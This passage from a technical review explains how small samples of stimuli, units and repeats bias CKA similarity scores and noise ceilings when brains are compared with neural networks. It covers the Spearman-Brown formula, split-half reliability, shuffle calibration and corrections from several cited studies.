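The true value is 1/g₁, and the last factor is the error. The numerator has no such error as long as X and Y contain different units. Stimulus-corrected CKA is therefore on average about

true CKA / √( (1 + (g₁ − 1)/p)(1 + (g₂ − 1)/q) )

If each side has 50 recorded units and an effective dimensionality of 100, each bracket is 2.98. Two samples from identical populations then score 1/2.98, or 0.34. A score of 0.9 would require 891 units on each side. When both sides have the same number of units and the same effective dimensionality, the factor has the form of the Spearman-Brown formula, which later sections use to predict the reliability of larger datasets.

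A comparison between a brain area and a network layer is less biased because the researcher can read out every unit in the layer. Only the bracketed term for the brain applies, so a perfect model scores 1/√2.98, or 0.58. The formula assumes that units have equal variance, and the error is larger if some units respond much more strongly than others.

Few stimuli and few units both bias naive CKA, and the two biases can partly cancel. The table shows approximate scores for 100 stimuli and 50 units per side, drawn from populations whose responses spread evenly over 100 directions.

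| Measure | Identical populations | Unrelated populations |
|---|---|---|
| True CKA | 1 | 0 |
| Naive CKA | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Stimulus-corrected CKA | 0.34 | 0 |

For identical populations, naive CKA is closer to the true value than the corrected score, but only because the upward bias from having few stimuli partly cancels the downward bias from having few units.

The shrinkage matters less for choosing between models than for comparing brain areas. When several fully measured networks are compared with one recording, the recording contributes the same shrinkage to every score, so on average the networks keep their order. Two brain areas usually differ in effective dimensionality and number of electrodes, so their scores can shrink by different amounts. Chun and colleagues found that the correction hardly changed the scores of two convolutional networks with V1 but raised those with V4 and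 IT considerably. In those two areas, the uncorrected scores were still rising as electrodes were added, up to the full number available.

### The correction for few units

The remedy parallels the one for stimuli. Chun and colleagues leave out the pairs in which a unit meets itself:

HSIC_c(X, X) = 1/(p(p − 1)) · Σₖ≠ₗ HSICₛ(xₖxₖ′, xₗxₗ′)

Here xₖ is the list of unit k's responses, and xₖxₖ′ is the kernel matrix of that unit alone. Unit-corrected CKA uses this estimator for the two terms in the denominator. The only change to the numerator is that each kernel matrix is divided by its number of units. If the same units appear on both sides, as in a comparison of two repeats, the numerator needs the new correction too.

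In the first section's comparison of two sets of electrodes from the same brain area, unit-corrected CKA stayed close to the true value of 1 even with very few electrodes. Naive and stimulus-corrected CKA both gave low scores. These scores were nearly the same because, with 2,000 images, there was little bias from few stimuli to correct.

The correction can reverse a conclusion. Chun and colleagues also tested whether a brain area represents two categories of objects differently, by comparing the same electrodes' responses to two sets of images. In this analysis, the electrodes are treated as the stimuli and the images as the units, and a low CKA means that the categories are well separated. In V1, stimulus-corrected CKA was low, which would suggest that this early area already distinguishes object categories. Unit-corrected CKA was close to 1 for every pair of categories, which fits better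 with what is known about V1.

The corrected score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and it can be erratic when the few recorded units hardly correlate with one another, because the denominator is then close to zero. A small bias also remains, since the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. Averaging the HSIC terms over several independent samples before taking the ratio reduces this bias, though in Chun and colleagues' data this averaging made little difference except with very few units.

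### What happens to the eigenvectors

Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, explain the loss in terms of patterns across the stimuli, which are the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. They hold the stimuli fixed and ask how these eigenvectors change when the matrix is computed from a small sample of units. Strong patterns in the population change little, but weaker ones mix, so that each of the corresponding eigenvectors in the sample is a blend of many from the population. They call this mixing delocalization.

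The change can be abrupt. Suppose one pattern has a large eigenvalue and all the others have an eigenvalue of 1. The top eigenvector in the sample resembles the strong pattern only if that pattern's eigenvalue exceeds 1 + √(m/p), which is 3 for 100 stimuli and 25 units. Below this threshold, the sample eigenvector is nearly orthogonal to the true pattern.

Kang and colleagues use this theory to work backward from a sample to the population in three steps:

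1. Assume that the population's eigenvalues fall off as a power law, so that the i-th is proportional to 1/i^(1+δ), and find the δ that best explains the eigenvalues in the sample.
2. From those eigenvalues, calculate how much each eigenvector in the sample should overlap with each eigenvector in the population.
3. Find the overlaps between the brain's population and the model that would best produce the observed overlaps after this blurring, keeping every overlap between 0 and 1.

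Only the strongest patterns are recoverable, but these largely determine CKA. In simulations with two identical populations, the method gave a CKA close to 1 from about 20 units, while the uncorrected score was far lower.

Kang and colleagues then took 20 of the 103 neurons in a recording from V2, the visual area after V1, and compared them with various models. Their estimates were consistently higher than the uncorrected scores. The correction can therefore be large, but its accuracy can't be checked here because nobody knows the true similarity between V2 and those models. The method also depends on the power law and assumes that averaging over repeats has removed most of the noise. Chun and colleagues' correction needs no assumption about the eigenvalues, but it gives only a single corrected score and doesn't show which patterns two systems share.

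In another simulation, having too few units reversed the ranking of two models. One model shared the brain's three strongest patterns, and the other shared the next three and had the higher true score. With 30 units, the first model scored higher because the weaker patterns were distorted more. This simulation used a form of singular vector CCA, which ignores eigenvalues once it has picked the patterns to compare. For CKA, the changes in eigenvalues and eigenvectors offset each other in the numerator, so having too few brain units should not favor one fully measured model over another on average. The order can still be wrong in any single small sample by chance.

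### CKA has no unbiased estimator

Each correction so far leaves some bias, and Xiong and colleagues prove that no correction can remove it completely. Their proof needs only a simple example. All the units in X respond to the stimuli with the same pattern. In Y, a share s of the units has this pattern and the rest have another, uncorrelated pattern of equal variance. The true CKA is

s / √(s² + (1 − s)²)

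A researcher who records q units from Y learns about s only from how many of them have the first pattern. That count follows a binomial distribution, so the average result of any estimator is a polynomial in s of degree at most q. The true CKA contains a square root and is not a polynomial, so no estimator of it can be unbiased over a whole range of values of s. The same argument rules out an unbiased estimator of the squared Procrustes distance.

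The proof does not say that the remaining bias is large. It does show that the difficulty comes from dividing by a square root, since each HSIC term has an unbiased estimator of its own. Xiong and colleagues therefore study a related measure without the division, the squared centered kernel distance:

D² = HSIC(X, X) + HSIC(Y, Y) − 2 HSIC(X, Y)

where each kernel matrix is again divided by its number of units. Using Chun and colleagues' estimator for the first two terms and Song and colleagues' for the third gives an unbiased estimate of D². Its variance is at most a constant times

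D²e + e², where e = 1/m + 1/p + 1/q

The typical error thus shrinks in proportion to √e for systems that differ, and faster, in proportion to e, for systems that are nearly identical. The number of dimensions of the stimulus space does not appear in e, so natural images need not require far more data than simple patterns.

With 1,000 stimuli and 50 units on each side, e is 0.041. Ten times as many stimuli would reduce it only to 0.0401, while twice as many units would reduce it to 0.021. Xiong and colleagues recommend keeping the numbers of stimuli and units roughly equal, unless one is much easier to increase. Recordings from V1, V4 and IT in two macaques followed the predicted pattern.

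A serious disadvantage of the distance for comparing brains with models is that it depends on the scale of each system's responses, and electrode voltages and artificial activations have no natural common scale. Rescaling both systems first would bring back the division. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this and do not argue that the distance should replace CKA. When they ranked pairs of networks and brain areas by similarity, however, small samples reproduced the full-data ranking better with the distance than with CKA. They think this is because CKA has to estimate the scale of each system as well as the agreement between them.

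### Noise from repeat to repeat

Leaving out comparisons of units with themselves also helps when each unit has its own independent noise. Such noise adds to a unit's variance but not to its average covariance with any other unit. In naive and stimulus-corrected CKA, the extra variance inflates the denominator and lowers the score. The corrected estimators never use a unit's variance. Xiong and colleagues find that their estimate of D² therefore remains unbiased even with one repeat per stimulus. The same is true of the HSIC terms in unit-corrected CKA.

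Noise is often correlated across neurons, for example when an animal's arousal changes from moment to moment. Suppose two units have a signal covariance of 0.1 and a noise covariance of 0.05. Their squared covariance should be 0.01, but single repeats give 0.0225. Averaging over two repeats halves the noise covariance and gives 0.0156, and averaging over 30 gives 0.0103. Recording more units or more stimuli does not reduce this error. If the noise covariance were −0.05, the single-repeat value would be too low, at 0.0025.

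Two repeats are enough to remove this bias. For each pair of units, Xiong and colleagues take one unit's responses from the first repeat and the other's from the second, then swap the repeats and average the two results. Noise that the two units share within a repeat then never enters the same product. If the two systems were recorded separately, only the HSIC of each system with itself needs this correction, and the HSIC between the systems can use trial averages.

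Shared noise also makes Chun and colleagues' test with two sets of electrodes harder to interpret. The monkeys saw most of the images only once, so both sets of electrodes responded to the same presentations, and any noise they shared counted as agreement. The score near 1 is good evidence that the correction works for small numbers of units, but it does not show how much of the agreement came from the images.

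### Using shuffled data as the zero point

Instead of deriving a correction for each measure, a researcher can find out what score unrelated data would get by shuffling. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* turns the shuffled control into a general method, which works for any similarity measure with a known maximum:

1. Compute the score s for the real pairing of stimuli.
2. Shuffle the rows of one response matrix and compute the score again, for example 200 times.
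3. Find the threshold t that only 5% of the scores exceed, counting the real one among them.
4. Report (s − t)/(1 − t), or 0 if s is below t.

A perfect score stays at 1, and unrelated data score above 0 at most 5% of the time. The 5% limit requires the stimuli to be interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several photographs of each object, the shuffling has to preserve the grouping.

Calibration comes close to the true CKA of 0.25 in the earlier example of partner units, where the naive score was 0.93. Shuffled data score about 0.91 on average, and rescaling from that average would give 0.25. The actual threshold is slightly higher, so the calibrated score is slightly below 0.25. In the study, calibrated CKA closely matches CKA with the analytical correction for few stimuli.

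It therefore has the same limitation. Xiong and colleagues object that an empirical zero point does not account for the bias from sampling only some of the stimuli or units. Every shuffle uses the same recorded units, so the denominator of CKA is the same in the shuffled scores as in the real one, and any error in it remains. In the table above, naive CKA was 0.50 for identical populations and 0.25 for unrelated ones. Taking 0.25 as the zero point gives the identical populations a score of (0.50 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.33, which is about the same as the stimulus-corrected score and still far from 1. Shuffling can show that two brain areas have something in common, but a low calibrated score may only mean that the researcher recorded too few units.

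### Searching for the best layer

Researchers often don't know which layer of a network to compare with a brain area or another network, so they try them all and report the highest score. The highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one, and deeper networks have more layers to compare. If M pairs of layers have chance scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected maximum is at most about μ plus a constant times σ√(log M). A network with 24 layers and another with 32 have 768 pairs. If the pairs were independent and their chance scores followed a normal distribution, the highest score would be about three standard deviations above the mean. Neighboring layers resemble each other, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

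Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still biases the result upward, because the maximum picks out the luckiest pair. Repeating the whole search on shuffled data corrects for this. The researcher applies the same shuffle to every layer of one network, finds the best pair, repeats this with many shuffles, and compares the real maximum with the shuffled ones. In simulations with unrelated networks, the raw maximum rose as the number of layers increased from 2 to 128, while the maximum calibrated this way stayed flat.

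*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* applied the method to Huh and colleagues' 2024 proposal that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow more capable, even when some learn from text and others from images. It compared 204 pairs of language and vision models on 1,024 images with matching texts, using the best pair of layers for each. The number of units per stimulus ranged from 0.19 to 8. For independent random data, increasing this ratio from 0.19 to 8 in both models would raise naive CKA from 0.16 to 0.89, so width alone could produce an apparent trend.

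The raw CKA scores rose with the language model's ability, as Huh and colleagues had reported. After calibration, the correlation with ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes. A measure that counts shared nearest neighbors kept a correlation of about 0.85. RBF CKA with a small bandwidth, which depends on the distances between nearby points, showed no similarity after calibration. The study concludes that as models become more capable, they increasingly place the same inputs near each other, but they do not converge on the distances between those inputs or on the overall arrangement. Comparisons between a language model and video models showed the same pattern.

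Missing units are not a concern in a comparison between artificial networks. The result is good evidence that much of the trend in raw CKA came from the models' width and depth. But a correlation of 0.45 is still well above zero, so the paper somewhat overstates the result when it says that the convergence "largely disappears" after calibration.

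## Split-half reliability and the Spearman-Brown formula

Correcting for small numbers of stimuli and units doesn't remove the noise in the trial averages, so even a perfect model scores below 1. To estimate how far below, researchers show the stimuli repeatedly and measure how well the responses agree across repeats. The method is easiest to follow for a single unit and a Pearson correlation, but a ceiling for whole populations starts from the same idea.

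### From half the repeats to all of them

Suppose a unit responds to a set of stimuli, each repeated n times. Let S be the variance of its signal across the stimuli and N the variance of the noise on a single repeat. Assume for now that the signal and the noise variance are the same on every repeat, and that the noise is independent of the signal and across repeats.

Averaging over all n repeats divides the noise variance by n, so the average has a total variance of S + N/n. Its reliability is the share of this variance that is signal:

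R = S / (S + N/n)

The researcher observes only the total, not S and N separately. Splitting the repeats into two halves gets around this. Each half has n/2 repeats, so its average has a variance of S + 2N/n. The two halves have independent noise, so the covariance between their averages is just S. The split-half correlation is therefore

r = S / (S + 2N/n)

This is the reliability of an average over half the repeats. To get from r to R, let q = N/(nS), the ratio of noise variance to signal variance in the full average. Then r = 1/(1 + 2q) and R = 1/(1 + q). Solving the first equation gives q = (1 − r)/(2r), and putting this into the second gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

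R = 2r / (1 + r)

Charles Spearman and William Brown each published the formula in 1910 for psychological tests, where people take the place of the stimuli and the questions take the place of the repeats. The blog post *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* derives the general version, which predicts the reliability after multiplying the number of repeats by k:

new reliability = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

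The simulated neuron in the first section had a signal variance of 0.5, a noise variance of 1 and four repeats. Each half averages two repeats, which reduces the noise variance to 0.5, so r = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The formula gives R = 1/1.5 = 0.67, which matches the two thirds calculated from the variances in that section. The general version also helps in choosing the number of repeats. A single repeat of this neuron has a reliability of 1/3, so k repeats have a reliability of k/(k + 2), and nine repeats would raise it to 0.82.

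### What a perfect model can reach

A perfect model predicts the signal exactly. Its covariance with the trial average is S, because the noise is independent of the signal. Its correlation with the trial average is therefore

S / √( S × (S + N/n) ) = √R

and it explains a share R of the variance. No other model can be expected to do better. Any model's predictions depend only on the stimulus, so they can covary with the signal but not with the noise. Their covariance with the signal can't exceed the square root of the product of the two variances, which limits the correlation with the data to √R.

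The square root appears because only one side of the comparison is noisy. Noise on either side multiplies the correlation by the square root of that side's reliability. If a lab repeated the whole experiment, both sets of trial averages would contain noise, so they would correlate at R. A perfect model's predictions contain no noise, so they would correlate with the trial averages at √R.

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses split-half reliability with networks that predict how authentic an image looks to people. The study split the human raters into two groups, correlated the groups' mean ratings across images, and applied the Spearman-Brown formula to get the reliability of the ratings. Because the networks' predictions also varied somewhat between ten variants of each model, the study multiplied this reliability by the mean correlation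 between variants, then took the square root.

The ceiling also has to match the data used to test the model. If a researcher tests the model on single repeats instead of averages, the ceiling is √(S/(S + N)). For the simulated neuron, this is 0.58 rather than 0.82, and recording more repeats does not raise it.

### The missing square root

With r = 0.5, R is 0.67 and the ceiling on the correlation is 0.82. A model that correlates with the data at 0.6 reaches 73% of that ceiling. If a researcher mistakes R for the ceiling, the same model appears to reach 90%. This model explains 36% of the total variance and a perfect model would explain 67%, so this model explains 54% of the explainable variance.

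The mistake matters most for noisy data. The last column of this table shows how a perfect model would score if a researcher divided its correlation by R.

| Split-half correlation r | Reliability R | Ceiling on the correlation, √R | Perfect model's apparent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 235% |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 147% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 122% |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 110% |
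| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 103% |

Scores above 100% might alert a researcher to the problem, but most models are far from perfect, and their inflated scores look plausible.

Split-half reliability is already a share of variance and needs no squaring. Van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart (2025), in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*, argue that comparing it with a model's correlation is a mistake that seems natural because split-half reliability is itself a correlation coefficient. Their systematic analysis of the literature suggests that this mistaken reading is the most common one. A "percentage of the noise ceiling" in a published paper is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper gives its formula.

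If a study divided the raw correlation by R, a reader can undo the error for a single unit. Multiplying the raw correlation by the reported fraction gives the share of the explainable variance, and the square root of that product gives the share of the ceiling correlation. In the example, 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the square root of 0.54 is 0.73.

Readers cannot always tell from a methods section whether the mistake occurred. Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021), in *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, split 20 runs of fMRI data into halves and describe the noise ceiling as the Spearman-Brown corrected correlation between them, without mentioning a square root. This corrected correlation is the right ceiling for variance explained, but it is too low for a correlation.

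Even when the ceiling includes the square root, a model's share of the ceiling correlation can be mistaken for its share of the explainable variance. In *TRIBE*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025) built a network that predicts fMRI responses to films from the video, sound and transcript. They estimated the ceiling from two films that each participant watched twice, and included the square root. Their model reached an average of 0.54 of the ceiling correlation, which they describe as 54% of the explainable variance. Squaring 0.54 gives 0.29, so the true share is closer to 30%.

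A model's predictions can correlate with a half-sample more strongly than the other half does, although some researchers skip the Spearman-Brown formula and treat r as the limit. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) split survey respondents into random halves 1,000 times and compared how the two halves ranked the questions on several quantities. On a quantity involving ideology, the halves correlated at only 0.35, while a language model's predictions correlated with a half-sample at 0.47. This was possible because the predictions contained no sampling noise. The ceiling for a half-sample is about √0.35, or 0.59, though the formulas hold only approximately here because these are rank correlations.

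Others report r as a lower bound. *Linking retinal sampling in neural encoding models to temporal profiles* (2026) does this for electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. The study correlated the average of five repeats with the average of the other five for the lower bound, and with the average of all ten for the upper bound. Under the assumptions above, the upper bound is √((1 + r)/2), and the true ceiling for the ten-repeat average lies between the two. For r = 0.5, the bounds are 0.5 and 0.87, and the ceiling is 0.82. But an electrode with no signal gets bounds of 0 and 0.71, because the average of all ten repeats includes the noise from the five. Such a wide range is of little use for weak responses, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives a single value from the same data.

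### How to split the repeats

Maier and colleagues, whose study of noise ceilings came up in the first section, recommend steps that amount to the following:

1. Divide the repeats at random into two equal halves and average the responses within each half.
2. Correlate the two averages across stimuli and apply the Spearman-Brown formula.
3. Do this for many random splits and average the results.
4. If the average is negative, replace it with zero.
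5. Take the square root if the model's score is a correlation, but not if it is variance explained.

Random splits avoid problems that fixed ones can cause. *Methods to split cognitive task data for estimating split-half reliability* (Pronk, Molenaar and colleagues, 2021) compares ways of splitting data from psychological tasks. Comparing the first half of a session with the second mixes up noise with learning and fatigue. Comparing odd with even trials balances these effects, but it fails if the task alternates between two kinds of trial, since each half then contains only one kind. These problems lowered the reliability estimate where they occurred in the paper's data. Their effects largely average out over many random splits.

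Pronk and colleagues also considered drawing two full-length samples with replacement, which suits tasks with complicated scoring rules. This method would be a poor choice for a noise ceiling because both samples come from the same repeats and so share noise. Even a unit with no signal would show a correlation of about 0.5 between the two samples.

There is no fixed rule for the number of splits. Kahveci and colleagues (2025), in *Reaction time task reliability is more accurately computed*, needed around 5,400 for a stable estimate in reaction time tasks. They also recommend giving both halves about the same number of trials for each stimulus. With few repeats, a researcher can use every possible split. If all stimuli use the same split, there are only three ways to halve four repeats and 462 ways to halve 12. Using more splits averages out the effect of how the repeats happen to be divided,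 but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having few stimuli or few repeats.

The sources average across splits at different steps, which changes the ceiling. Kahveci and colleagues average the correlations before the Spearman-Brown correction, Maier and colleagues average after the correction but before the square root, and the blog post averages after the square root. If two splits give correlations of 0.2 and 0.6, the resulting ceilings are 0.76, 0.74 and 0.72, respectively. For units with a strong signal, the correlations usually vary so little across splits that the difference is negligible.

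Weak units are harder to correct because some of their split-half correlations are negative by chance. The Spearman-Brown formula enlarges negative values more than positive ones, turning 0.2 into 0.33 but −0.2 into −0.5, and −0.5 into −2. Pronk and colleagues therefore reported uncorrected correlations for a task whose estimates could be negative. In *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019) set the ceiling to zero whenever the split-half correlation is negative, reasoning that no model can then do better than chance. Setting negative correlations to zero separately for each split would remove the estimates that are negative by chance but keep those that are high by chance, so Maier and colleagues average across splits first.

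An odd number of repeats can't be split into equal halves. For 25 repeats, the error from splitting them 12 and 13 is negligible. For three repeats, the formula can underestimate R by up to 6%. One solution is to leave out a random repeat in each split and use the general formula, with k equal to the total number of repeats divided by the number in each half. Maier and colleagues instead recommend an estimator that doesn't require halves.

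### Estimating the variances directly

The spread of responses to the same stimulus already shows how large the noise is. To use it, a researcher first subtracts each repeat's mean across the stimuli. The next step is to compute the variance across repeats for each stimulus, with n − 1 as the divisor, and average it over stimuli. This gives an estimate of N. The variance of the trial averages across stimuli estimates S + N/n. The reliability is then

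R = 1 − (N/n) / (variance of the trial averages)

For the simulated neuron, the noise variance is 1 and the trial averages have a variance of 0.75. With four repeats, R = 1 − 0.25/0.75 = 0.67, as before. Dividing by n instead of n − 1 would lower the estimated noise variance to 0.75 and raise R to 0.75.

This estimator involves no random splits, so it gives the same result every time, and it works with two or more repeats. Maier and colleagues prove that, with enough stimuli and every possible split included, it equals the split-half estimate if the halves of each split have the same variance. Otherwise the split-half estimate is slightly higher, because a correlation divides by the geometric mean of the two variances, which is smaller than their ordinary average when the variances differ. In the brain recordings they analyzed, the two estimates were nearly the same.

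The split-half method works with any measure of agreement between two sets of data, including measures for which nobody has derived a variance formula. This is a stronger argument for the method than the one Lage-Castellanos and colleagues give, which is that it reflects every source of variability because it needs no estimate of the variance of the responses. Noise variance measured directly from the repeats reflects the same variability.

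### When the signal changes between repeats

Maier and colleagues asked what happens to these estimates when the unit's signal is not the same on every repeat. An animal may be less alert later on, electrodes may shift between sessions, and an image seen for the first time may cause a different response than a familiar one. They model the response on repeat number ℓ as

response = constant + Σₖ wₖ(ℓ) φₖ + noise

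where each φₖ is a pattern across the stimuli. The patterns are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. The weight wₖ(ℓ) is the strength with which the unit expresses pattern k on repeat ℓ. If the weights never change, this reduces to the earlier model of a fixed signal plus noise.

If the weights do change, let S be the variance of the signal after averaging over the n repeats, and let V be the variance of each weight across repeats, summed over the patterns. A model that predicts the averaged signal perfectly explains S/(S + N/n) of the variance. With many stimuli, the variance-based estimate instead approaches

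( S − V/(n − 1) ) / ( S + N/n )

The split-half estimate has the same numerator when it includes all splits, so both estimates are too low by an amount roughly proportional to 1/n.

A noiseless unit with four repeats shows why. It responds with pattern A on two repeats and with an uncorrelated pattern B of equal variance on the other two. The trial average is an equal mix of A and B, so a model that predicts this mix correlates at 1 with the data. Of the three possible splits, one puts both A repeats in one half and both B repeats in the other, so the halves correlate at 0. The other two splits put one A repeat and one B repeat in each half, so the halves correlate at 1. The average reliability is 0.67, and the estimated ceiling is 0.82 instead of 1. With 12 repeats, six of each pattern, the reliability would be 0.91.

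It is debatable whether 0.82 is wrong here. Maier and colleagues count as signal anything a model could predict if it knew the conditions on each repeat. If signal is only what recurs every time the stimulus appears, the switching between A and B is noise, and a low estimate is appropriate. Their definition is more useful for finding how well a model could possibly fit the recorded responses than for predicting a new session.

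Maier and colleagues compared their formulas with three sets of human recordings:

| Recording | Stimuli | Repeats | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS fMRI | 100 images | 12, from one participant over 12 sessions | 1,049 voxels in V1 |
| THINGS EEG | 200 images | 80, from one participant over 4 sessions | 1,700 combinations of channel and time point |
| Sherlock fMRI | 1,976 time points in a 48-minute television episode | 16 people who each watched it once | 296 voxels in V1 and 327 in IT |

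In the Sherlock recordings, different people take the place of repeats, so the signal certainly changes between them. Nobody knows the true ceiling of a real recording, so Maier and colleagues also simulated 100 voxels to resemble each dataset. In simulations with a constant signal, the split-half and variance-based estimates both matched the true ceiling, except for weak voxels with few repeats. In simulations of the Sherlock data, where the weights varied between viewers, both estimates were too low by the predicted amount.

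The estimates from the real recordings changed with the number of repeats much as the simulated estimates did. This supports the model, but we cannot tell from it how far off the estimates were, because many combinations of noise and changing weights produce the same curves with different true ceilings. If the signal changed a great deal, the ceiling could be anywhere between the estimate and 1. Maier and colleagues assumed a constant signal when they simulated the two THINGS recordings, but they note that the signal may have changed between sessions in those recordings too.

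A common lower bound on the ceiling for a single repeat is the correlation between one repeat and the average of the others. A common upper bound is the correlation between one repeat and the average of all repeats, including that one. If the signal is constant and the noise is similar across repeats, the true ceiling lies between these bounds, and both approach it as repeats accumulate. If the signal changes, both approach a value that is too low. In the simulated Sherlock data, the upper bound fell below the true ceiling from about eight repeats onward.

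### Weak units and shared noise

Two other problems push the estimate up. One is the rule that replaces negative reliabilities with zero. For a unit with no signal and 100 stimuli, the split-half correlation scatters around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Half of the time it is negative and the ceiling is set to 0. The rest of the time it is positive by chance, and the square root enlarges these small values. Over many such units, the average ceiling from a single split is about 0.18, although the true value is 0.

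Adding stimuli reduces the bias only slowly, and with 10,000 stimuli the average would still be about 0.06. Maier and colleagues show that the bias for very weak units can shrink as slowly as in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of stimuli, so dividing it by ten could take 10,000 times as many stimuli. For units with a clear signal, the bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of stimuli. Adding repeats also helps by raising a weak unit's reliability away from zero. The blog post's author had used the split-half formula for visual neurons with hundreds of images and around 50 repeats each, where this bias should be small for most responsive neurons.

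The other problem is noise that recurs across repeats. If a scanner's signal drifts the same way in every run and the images always appear in the same order, the drift adds the same error to an image's response each time, so the halves agree partly because of the drift. Suppose the simulated neuron still has a noise variance of 1 on a single repeat, but 0.1 of this is identical across all four repeats. The covariance between the halves rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the estimated ceiling is 0.85. A perfect model would reach only 0.78, because averaging cannot remove the shared noise. Neither more splits nor the variance-based estimator would reveal the error, because both treat anything that repeats as signal.

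Maier and colleagues suggest filtering out slow drifts before estimating the ceiling. If a scene reliably changes viewers' heart rate or gaze direction, however, they do not count the effect on the recording as noise, because it recurs with the stimulus and a model of the stimulus could in principle predict it. Noise that several units share within one repeat is harmless here, since the calculation uses only one unit at a time.

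### Reporting a range instead of a single score

When the signal may have changed between repeats, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval for the normalized score. The lower end is the model's raw score, which would be the correct normalized score if the true ceiling were 1. The upper end is the raw score divided by the estimated ceiling, capped at 1. For example, a model with a correlation of 0.6 and an estimated ceiling of 0.82 would have an interval of 0.6 to 0.73.

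This interval accounts only for the possibility that the estimated ceiling is too low. If shared noise or a weak signal has made the estimate too high, the correct normalized score can lie above the upper end. The interval also leaves out the uncertainty from a limited number of stimuli, so it is not a confidence interval. It is still more informative than a single percentage, especially with few repeats, when a changing signal can lower the estimate the most.

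Maier and colleagues derived these results for encoding models, which predict each unit's response from the stimulus, and did not cover RSA. CKA gives one score for a whole population and does not predict the responses of single units, so its ceiling must be derived separately.

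## A noise ceiling for CKA

Researchers have adapted the single-unit methods in several ways to estimate a ceiling for a whole population, but not all of these adaptations work for CKA.

### How researchers estimate a ceiling for a population

In *TAVAE*, Meszéna, Murray and colleagues (2026) recorded from V1 in mice that had learned to lick for a grating at 45° and hold back for one at 135°. They compared the responses with those of a network trained on natural images and adapted to the same task, using linear CKA over seven grating orientations, with neurons grouped by preferred orientation. The network's score was its average CKA with single repeats, of which there were 40 per grating. The ceiling was the CKA between the mice's trial averages and their single repeats. The adapted network scored 0.71 against a ceiling of 0.77. For mice that had not learned the task, an unadapted network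 scored 0.72 against a ceiling of 0.90.

Another approach is to split the units. *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* divided the neurons from each macaque visual area into random halves, computed a table of dissimilarities from each half, and correlated the two tables. After 100 splits and a Spearman-Brown correction, the ceilings ranged from 0.52 in V1, with 102 neurons, to 0.79 in IT, with 168. An August 2026 correction to the paper reported a software fault that affected the scores of networks trained with two of the five learning rules. The fault should not have changed the ceilings, because they depend only on the recordings.

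Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, split the repeats and use the result to correct the score itself. They argue that a good model should resemble a brain as closely as one animal's brain resembles another's, which requires a comparison between animals that noise does not distort. Their formula for RSA is

corrected RSA(A, B) = RSA(A₁, B₂) / √( RSA\*(A₁, A₂) × RSA\*(B₁, B₂) )

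A₁ and A₂ are averages over two halves of animal A's repeats, B₁ and B₂ are the corresponding averages for animal B, and the asterisk marks a value after the Spearman-Brown correction. Feather and colleagues say that common similarity measures in general need this kind of correction, so CKA is an obvious candidate.

None of these studies applies the Spearman-Brown formula to CKA itself. Whether the formula would work for CKA depends on how noise affects CKA, which follows from CKA's definition.

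### What noise does to the score

Suppose a researcher records a set of units and averages each unit's responses over all n repeats. Assume that there are many stimuli, that the signal is the same on every repeat, and that the noise is independent of the signal and across repeats. Different units may share noise within a repeat.

Let S be the covariance matrix of the signals, with one entry for each pair of units, and let N be the covariance matrix of the noise that remains in the full average. For a single unit, S is the signal variance, as before, but N is now the noise variance after averaging, not the variance on one repeat. The second form of linear CKA requires only covariances:

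- The full average has covariance S + N.
- An average over half the repeats has covariance S + 2N, because it contains twice as much noise variance.
- Two averages over separate repeats have a covariance of S with each other, because their noise is independent.
- A perfect model, which reproduces the signal exactly, has covariance S both with itself and with the data.

Writing ‖·‖ for the Frobenius norm, as before, this gives

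half-to-half CKA = ‖S‖² / ‖S + 2N‖²

repeat CKA = ‖S‖² / ‖S + N‖²

ceiling for a perfect model = ‖S‖² / (‖S‖ ‖S + N‖) = ‖S‖ / ‖S + N‖

Repeat CKA is the CKA score the same units would get between two runs of the experiment, with n repeats in each run. The ceiling is the square root of repeat CKA, because a perfect model adds no noise.

The same factor, ‖S‖/‖S + N‖, multiplies the score of every noise-free model, including imperfect ones, because noise in the recording does not change a model's covariance with the data and so affects only the denominator. No noise-free model can be expected to score above the ceiling, and noise does not change the order of these models on average.

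*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) works out an extreme case. If strong, independent noise in many units dominates one of two otherwise identical representations, naive CKA falls to at most about √(k/m), where k is the number of independent directions in the signal and m is the number of stimuli. With five directions and 100 stimuli, this bound is about 0.22. The bound goes to 0 as the number of stimuli grows, so the remaining similarity comes from having few stimuli.

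A population can have a much higher ceiling than its individual units. Suppose 200 units each have a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1 in the full average, the noise is independent across units, and the signals have an effective dimensionality of 10. A perfect model explains only half of each unit's variance, but its CKA with the population is 0.93. This is because the noise adds only to each unit's variance, and the signal covariances among thousands of pairs of units outweigh it. Averaging the ceilings of the single units would give a ceiling for CKA that is far too low.

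Shared noise lowers the ceiling more than independent noise does. If every pair of units in this example also has a noise correlation of 0.1, and the shared fluctuation lies in a direction that contains no signal, the ceiling drops to 0.90. Recording more units can raise it only to 0.95, whereas without shared noise it would approach 1.

### Why the Spearman-Brown formula fails for split repeats

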